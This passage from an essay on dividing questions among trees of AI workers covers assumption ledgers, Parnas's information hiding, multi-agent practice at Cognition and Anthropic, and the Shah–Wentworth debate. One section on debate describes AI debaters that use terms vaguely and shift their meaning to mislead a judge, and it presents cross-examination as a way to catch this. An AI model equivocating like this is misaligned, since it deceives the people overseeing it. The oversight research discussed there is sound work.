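This suggests that workers in a tree of questions need a way to request a change to an entry, and need to be told when others change one. Suppose the maintenance worker finds that the electric bus will save $4,000 a year for six years and then $12,000 a year for six. Under A4, the worker reports the average, $8,000. But the root will discount that figure as if the saving were the same every year, which at 5% overstates its present value by more than $5,000. Only the maintenance worker can see the problem, and should ask the parent to change A4 so that workers report each year separately. The size of the effect in VERDICT may not carry over, because no program can identify for the bus workers exactly which entry caused a failure.

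Rechecking also takes time. On one of the two deep modules, 32 agents completed their first round 19 times as fast as a single agent would have, but the overall speed-up was only sevenfold once they had reconciled their contracts. On a program with chains three levels deep, the overall speed-up was twelvefold. Agents on the deep modules took up to about eight rounds to settle, and those on the shallower programs took two to four. A parent should therefore try hardest to get an entry right before sending it out when the tree is deep and many answers depend on the entry.

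Revisions could go on forever, so VERDICT limits the number of rounds each agent gets. An agent that runs out of rounds leaves its remaining events unanswered, and its results don't count as settled. Even when every agent has settled, the proof still depends on the caller of the outermost function meeting that function's requirements.

### Making sure that workers have the new version

Xue and colleagues' agents must register which parts of a contract they use. When the owner revises one of those parts, the software notifies the agents registered for it and marks them "stale". A stale agent can't finish its task until it has read the new contract and registered again.

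In runs of Opus 4.6 on 104 programming tasks, a revised interface triggered notices to dependent agents in 62% of the tasks. The researchers did not measure the effect of the stale marks alone, but adding the whole contract system, including the placeholder code and the automatic checks, reduced token use by 13%.

The system makes sure an agent reads the revision but leaves the agent to adapt its own code. A fuel worker could likewise read that the route had changed and still return $16,000. VERDICT is stricter because an agent has to prove the affected results again. In a tree of questions, a checker would need to compare the revised answer with the revised entry, and a worker whose answer hasn't changed could be asked to explain why.

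In the bus tree, many workers will already have finished by the time an entry changes. The parent then has to find the answers that cite the entry and send those questions to new workers. Suppose it reruns the maintenance branch for the suburban route but misses the fuel branch. Adding $16,000 to $5,750 then gives $21,750 a year, which is wrong for both routes. This is the same kind of error as the original $42,900, but now a program can catch it. The fuel answer cites version 1 of A5 and the maintenance answer cites version 2, so the merge step can block the addition.

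## When is it better to divide the work differently?

If the route changes, the parent has to trace both the fuel and the maintenance branches, because both depend on it. If a choice affected only one branch, those working on the others wouldn't need to know about it or any later changes to it. So before writing a ledger, the parent can consider whether different subquestions would share fewer assumptions.

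### Keeping each choice in one branch

*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compares two ways of dividing a small program among programmers. The program reads lines of text and makes every "circular shift" of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end. For instance, the line "city buys buses" also gives "buys buses city" and "buses city buys". The program then prints all the shifts in alphabetical order.

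In the usual division, each step of the process is a separate module, or work assignment. One module reads the lines into memory, another lists the shifts, a third alphabetises them and a fourth prints them. A small control module runs the others in order. These four modules all work directly on the stored text, so every programmer has to know exactly how the first module stores it.

In Parnas's alternative, a storage module holds the lines, and the other modules can reach them only through its functions. For example, CHAR(r,w,c) returns character c of word w in line r. No other module's code depends on how the storage module stores the characters. The shifting module similarly returns any shift on request, and the other modules work the same way whether it stored that shift or computed it when called.

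Parnas listed five decisions that a team might later want to change, and traced which modules each change would affect:

| Decision to change | Division by steps | Parnas's division |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | input | input |
| Keeping all lines in memory | every module | line storage |
| Packing four characters into each unit of memory | every module | line storage |
| Indexing the shifts instead of storing them | shifting, alphabetising, output | shifting |
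| Alphabetising the whole list at once | alphabetising, output | alphabetising |

Parnas called the principle information hiding. Each module contains a design decision that the rest of the system doesn't rely on. The two finished programs could be identical, since only the division of the work differs.

The programmers still have to agree on the functions' names, inputs and outputs, but this is simpler than agreeing on a memory format, so they can start separate work sooner. Parnas elsewhere described an interface as the set of assumptions that programmers need to make about each other's programs, which nearly describes an assumption ledger. He also criticised his own design for fixing the order of the shifts when the other modules didn't need a particular order. A ledger entry can also specify more than the branches have to share.

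Parnas later recalled an incident that had influenced the idea. Two colleagues, one working on a compiler and one on a database, exchanged the details of a shared format on a napkin. The format then changed, but the compiler team kept using the old one. The two products failed when the teams combined them, and it took some time to find out why.

The electric bus question could instead be divided by bus, with one worker estimating all the running costs of the diesel bus and another all those of the electric bus. Only the diesel worker would then have to consider exhaust fluid, so the ledger wouldn't need A2. But the original workers estimated savings, so costs that are the same for both buses never came up. Under the new division, one worker might include $60,000 a year for the driver and the other might leave it out. The ledger would therefore need a new assumption about whether to include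 that cost.

A closer equivalent of the storage module would be a branch that only converts yearly amounts into 12-year totals. The fuel and maintenance workers would return yearly figures and never use the discount rate. This adds a question to the tree, much as Parnas's division adds calls between modules, which he warned could slow the program down.

Parnas based his argument on the design of a program that a good programmer could write in a week or two, and he did not measure the benefit. His argument is strongest when people know which decisions are likely to change, because they then know which ones to hide.

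### Ten thousand pages for everyone

IBM's Operating System/360 project took the opposite approach in the 1960s. Brooks (1995), who managed the project, recalls in *The Mythical Man-Month After 20 Years* that every programmer had a copy of the project workbook, which grew to over 10,000 pages. At two minutes a page, one programmer would need more than eight working weeks to read it once. Every copy also needed updating after each revision.

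Brooks had defended this openness in his 1975 book, *The Mythical Man-Month*, and called Parnas's idea a "recipe for disaster". Twenty years later he wrote, "Parnas was right, and I was wrong." He now thought information hiding was the only way to raise the level of software design.

Brooks judged hiding the work more robust when the design changes, but he saw some merit in exposing all of it to everybody. Harlan Mills, another writer on programming, had argued that exposure improves quality, because colleagues spot flaws and nobody wants to look careless. Brooks agreed that programmers who can't see the other side of an interface may misunderstand what it does, and that this causes bugs.

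Brooks based this judgment on his experience as a manager, without a controlled comparison. The workbook also contained everything about the project, while a ledger lists only what branches share. His experience is therefore a better argument against letting a ledger grow than against having a short one.

### Leaving the choice to the merge step

The parent can make a choice itself when it combines the branches' answers, so that no branch has to make it. This works only if each answer contains enough information to support any of the options. For example, the parent can't recover the yearly savings if the maintenance worker returns only "$70,900", but if the worker returns "$70,900, from equal yearly savings discounted at 5%", the parent can divide by 8.863 to get $8,000 a year.

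Conversion works for choices that enter at the end of a branch's reasoning, such as the discount rate, the currency or how to round. If a choice changes the estimates themselves, such as where to charge the buses, the parent would have to ask the question again.

When the answers are text, the parent can rewrite them. LangChain's *How and when to build multi-agent systems* notes that Anthropic's research tool uses several agents to search but has a single agent write the whole report in one call. The searchers then don't need to agree on style, terms or the order of topics. Chacón Sartori's merger also recovered well when it had the full specification, but it was able to redo the branches' work, and the parent in a large tree can't do that.

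The research tool still needed careful instructions for each subagent. At first the lead agent gave short ones, such as "research the semiconductor shortage", and subagents misread them or repeated each other's searches. Anthropic concluded that each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Most of this is specific to each subagent, so a shared list of assumptions wouldn't replace it.

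### Asking in order

If one subquestion settles something that the others need, the parent can ask it first and include the answer in the rest. The main drawback is that this takes longer. Suppose each node in the 781-node tree takes 15 minutes, including merging.

| How parents ask | Total time |
|---|---|
| Every parent asks all its children at once | 1 hour 15 minutes |
| One extra worker settles a choice, then the tree runs as above | 1 hour 30 minutes |
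| The root asks its five children one after another | 5 hours 15 minutes |
| Every parent asks its children one after another | about 195 hours |

Asking one question early adds little delay, but answering every question in the tree one after another gives up nearly all the benefit of having many workers. OpenAI's guide for developers recommends a single agent when each step depends directly on the one before, since extra agents would only wait for each other.

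Answering subquestions in sequence works well for choices that depend on earlier work. For example, a worker might have to read the timetable before anyone knows the bus's yearly mileage. Sequence is less suitable for conventions. If the maintenance worker copies the fuel worker's conventions, the two answers will be consistent, but the city will end up treating future money however the fuel worker usually does. An early mistake also passes to every later worker, who may have no reason to question it.

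Some choices depend on each other. The best charger may depend on the route, and the best route may depend on where the chargers are. No order of questions solves this, so the parent has to alternate between the two questions or give both to one worker.

### Giving one worker everything

Walden Yan of Cognition took the last option furthest. According to the account on jxnl.co, if a system does use subagents, it should show them everything the main agent saw, including the full history of its actions, and not just the original task. *Cognition / Devin*, a summary of the company's 2025 argument, explains that by the time an agent delegates, it has used tools and made decisions that affect what the subtask means.

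Even if two subagents that start together can both read the full history, neither can read the decisions the other makes next. Cognition therefore recommended a single agent working in one continuous thread. A ledger shares much less than Yan wanted, since it passes on selected conclusions without the work that led to them.

Cognition revised this advice in April 2026. It says a narrower class of multi-agent system now works, "where agents contribute intelligence while writes stay single-threaded". Several agents can investigate, advise or review, but only one makes the changes.

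ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) describes Cognition's main example, in which one agent writes code and another reviews it without seeing the first agent's instructions or history. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each proposed set of changes, about 58% of them severe. It has a shorter context and can question things the coder accepted, such as an insecure design the user asked for. The coder then uses the instructions to decide which complaints to act on. These are Cognition's figures for its own product, without a comparison to a reviewer that shares the coder's context, so they don't show how much the isolation helps.

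The last step would be useful in a tree of questions. If a checker without the ledger objected to "$8,000 a year", the worker, who has read A4, could dismiss that objection and still act on a complaint about the repair estimate.

Cognition also runs managers that divide a week's work among child agents. Cognition says it gives each child a fresh start because one agent that handles too much loses focus. Managers can send corrections to the children while they work. ZenML says there is still no solution for when a child discovers something its siblings need to know. A ledger has the same problem with choices that come up during the work.

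Anthropic also recommends starting with one agent. Its *Building multi-agent systems* lists three situations in which several agents do better: when irrelevant material would clutter a single context, when work can run in parallel, and when parts of the job need different tools or instructions. In the company's tests, multi-agent systems typically used three to ten times as many tokens as one agent on equivalent tasks.

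Anthropic's advice on where to divide work is much like Parnas's. The same agent should write a feature and its tests, because it already knows why it made each decision. In one experiment, Anthropic assigned planning, coding, testing and reviewing to different agents, and they used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. Its example of a good division is studying market trends in Asia and in Europe separately. Even those two tasks share a few choices. If the researchers don't agree on these, both or neither might count Turkey, and they might report sales in different currencies.

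Extra agents have helped most with wide searches. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's result that a team led by Claude Opus 4 beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal research test. In one task, the team found the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, but the single agent didn't. Each company's board can be looked up separately, so the agents had little to agree on. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* warns that multiple agents are a poor fit for tasks where they all need the same context or depend heavily on one another.

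More recent models have not removed that limit. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four Claude agents chose between two options, such as two properties to buy. The facts shared by all four agents favoured the wrong option, and the decisive facts were divided among them. After discussion, groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of episodes, and groups running the other models did so in 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

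The same work includes a search for security flaws in 15 software projects, a task where missing a flaw in one file doesn't spoil the search of another. A team of 45 agents with a shared forum found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the team found were outside the areas that the independent agents had to search. The team found 12 of the independent agents' 21 flaws and many that they missed, so the forum may have broadened the search. But within the areas that the independent agents had to search, the two methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw, so the independent agents didn't need the forum to work efficiently.

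The bus question should go to one worker. The two estimates and the subtraction fit on a page, and a worker who did all three would be much less likely to discount only one of the estimates. Dividing the work makes more sense when the reading is too long for one context, or when people need to check each step separately. Even then, a parent can give one worker the two or three subquestions that share the most choices and divide the rest.

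### Teaching the conventions in advance

Nodes don't have to be given a convention at run time if the model has already been trained to follow it. A company could train its model to state all amounts in today's prices and to report yearly figures unless the question specifies otherwise. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has pointed out that this gives trees of AI models an advantage over human organisations. Each employee has to learn a procedure separately, but all the copies of a model can benefit from one effort to develop it.

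Training also makes the convention a habit, which matters because models are worse at following rules that go against their habits. Text that never changes doesn't count toward a low-bandwidth worker's message limit.

Copies of a model agree on many things without being trained to. When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time to build a game, 18 of them gave their separate lines of work in the shared code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". The names were supposed to keep their work apart, so agreement was a problem here, though it would help if they were choosing a date format. A shared convention can make workers do different things only if it refers to something that differs between them. For example, "whoever has the fuel question counts the exhaust fluid" would give the count to one worker, while "count the exhaust fluid" would make every worker count it.

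Similar agents can also all make the same bad choice. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents that shared a system with limited capacity all checked it many times a second to get their jobs through. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

Conventions are worth teaching to a model in advance only if they are general enough. Assuming today's prices qualifies, but assuming the downtown route doesn't. Taught conventions are also slow to correct, because a parent can edit a ledger in a minute but can't retrain the model halfway through a question. A sensible mixture is to teach the defaults and use the ledger only for exceptions.

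### Questioning the answers afterwards

A parent could also send no list and ask workers what they meant only when two answers seem to conflict. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano developed a version of this for debate, in which two AI models argue about an answer in front of a judge. In a 2020 report, they described debaters who use a term vaguely and shift its meaning when an opponent attacks it. Their remedy, cross-examination, lets the opponent question a separate copy of the debater that doesn't know how the argument continued. The opponent can then hold the debater to the definition the copy gives.

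Suppose a debater defends the claim that the electric bus comes out $42,900 ahead. The opponent might proceed like this:

1. It shows one copy only the fuel claim and asks whether $192,000 would change if the discount rate rose. The copy answers that it would not.
2. It shows another copy only the maintenance claim and asks the same about $70,900. This copy answers that it would fall.
3. It gives both replies to the judge, who can see the contradiction without reading anything else in the tree.

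The copies can't confer, so they can't invent a common story. A debater who expects these questions has a reason to decide what its terms mean before using them.

Cross-examination needs far less text than a broadcast. At 200 tokens per exchange, even 100 exchanges would take 20,000 tokens, compared with 468,600 for sending the ledger to all 781 nodes. The judge also has little to read. But the opponent has to read both branches and suspect a conflict, and by then the workers have finished, so somebody has to redo a branch. Cross-examination also tests only whether the answers agree. If both copies had discounted at 5%, they would pass, although the city never chose that rate.

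### When nobody knows the division yet

Most of these methods assume that the parent can find sensible subquestions. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objects that for many hard problems, nobody knows a good division beforehand. In Vaniver's example of a tree that proves a conjecture, Hugh asks separate copies to prove lemmas A, B and C. But noticing that those lemmas would be enough may be the hardest part of the proof.

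This is a particular problem for a ledger, because nobody can list the choices that subquestions share before knowing what the subquestions are.

Much of the discussion that followed was about whether human organisations are a fair guide. Wentworth thought that bureaucracies work badly and that a tree of imitated humans would inherit their problems. Wei Dai replied that economists' explanations of such failures rely on people having different interests. Copies of one person with the same goal and almost unlimited free labour might avoid most of these failures.

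Wentworth answered that much of the difficulty is a lack of information. He had worked at startups where about 20 people mostly wanted the same thing and still had plenty of coordination problems. Another participant described housemates who, early in the pandemic, spent hours every week negotiating rules about what they could do. They then switched to charging one dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. The negotiations got shorter, although the housemates had trusted each other all along.

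That example suggests using a price as a compact ledger entry. If the city puts a price on each tonne of carbon dioxide, the workers can weigh emissions against costs in cases that the parent never thought of. One number can replace a long list of rules, provided that the choices are trade-offs between amounts.

Shah argued that size also makes a difference. After 100 rounds of amplification with two subquestions each, a tree would approximate 2¹⁰⁰ workers, who could use methods that no human organisation could. Wentworth replied that organisations seem to get worse as they grow. He accepted Shah's point about preparing procedures once for all the copies, but wanted people to test this on human teams now. When another participant asked whether the tree could devote 90% or 99% of its work to organising itself, he answered that the tree would have to work out how to do that too, which looked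 about as hard as the original problem.

Shah and Wentworth both relied largely on intuition, and they agreed more about small teams than about large ones. Shah expected a group of copies of himself to do much better than he would alone. Wentworth expected the same of a small team of copies of himself, partly because they would choose not to use very many copies.

None of these replies explains how to list the entries for an unfamiliar question. Asking subquestions one at a time partly solves this, because the parent needs to know only the next one and can change its plan after each answer. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* is more optimistic about dividing work in general. It predicts that agents can split up most economically important tasks, partly because they can share some context when they need to. If so, Wentworth's objection would apply mainly to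 research and other work where the structure of the problem is unknown.

### Choosing between them

The best method depends on how many choices the branches share, how early somebody knows about them, and how many branches each choice affects.

| Method | Shared choices | When somebody has to know them | Branches that each choice affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep each choice in one branch | any number, if the question divides that way | before dividing the question | one, after the new division |
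| Decide at the merge step | few, all applied at the end | before merging | any number |
| Ask in order | few | once an early answer arrives | those asked later |
| Give one worker everything | many, and tangled together | while working | most of them |
| Teach in advance | many, if they recur in other questions | long before the question | nearly all |
| Cross-examine | few, but nobody knows which | after the answers arrive | usually two |
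| Broadcast a ledger | several, specific to the question | before sending the subquestions | most of them |

A parent can decide separately how to handle each entry. In the bus ledger, training could cover A1 and A3, which apply to almost any question about costs. A2 could become one line in the fuel question and another in the maintenance question. The root already handles the discounting in A4. The city could settle the route in A5 first, and the parent could then write the mileage into the two questions that need it. A6 could go only in the maintenance question, since no other worker needs it. No entry would then need to go to every worker, but the parent would still have to ask both workers whether they had counted the charger.
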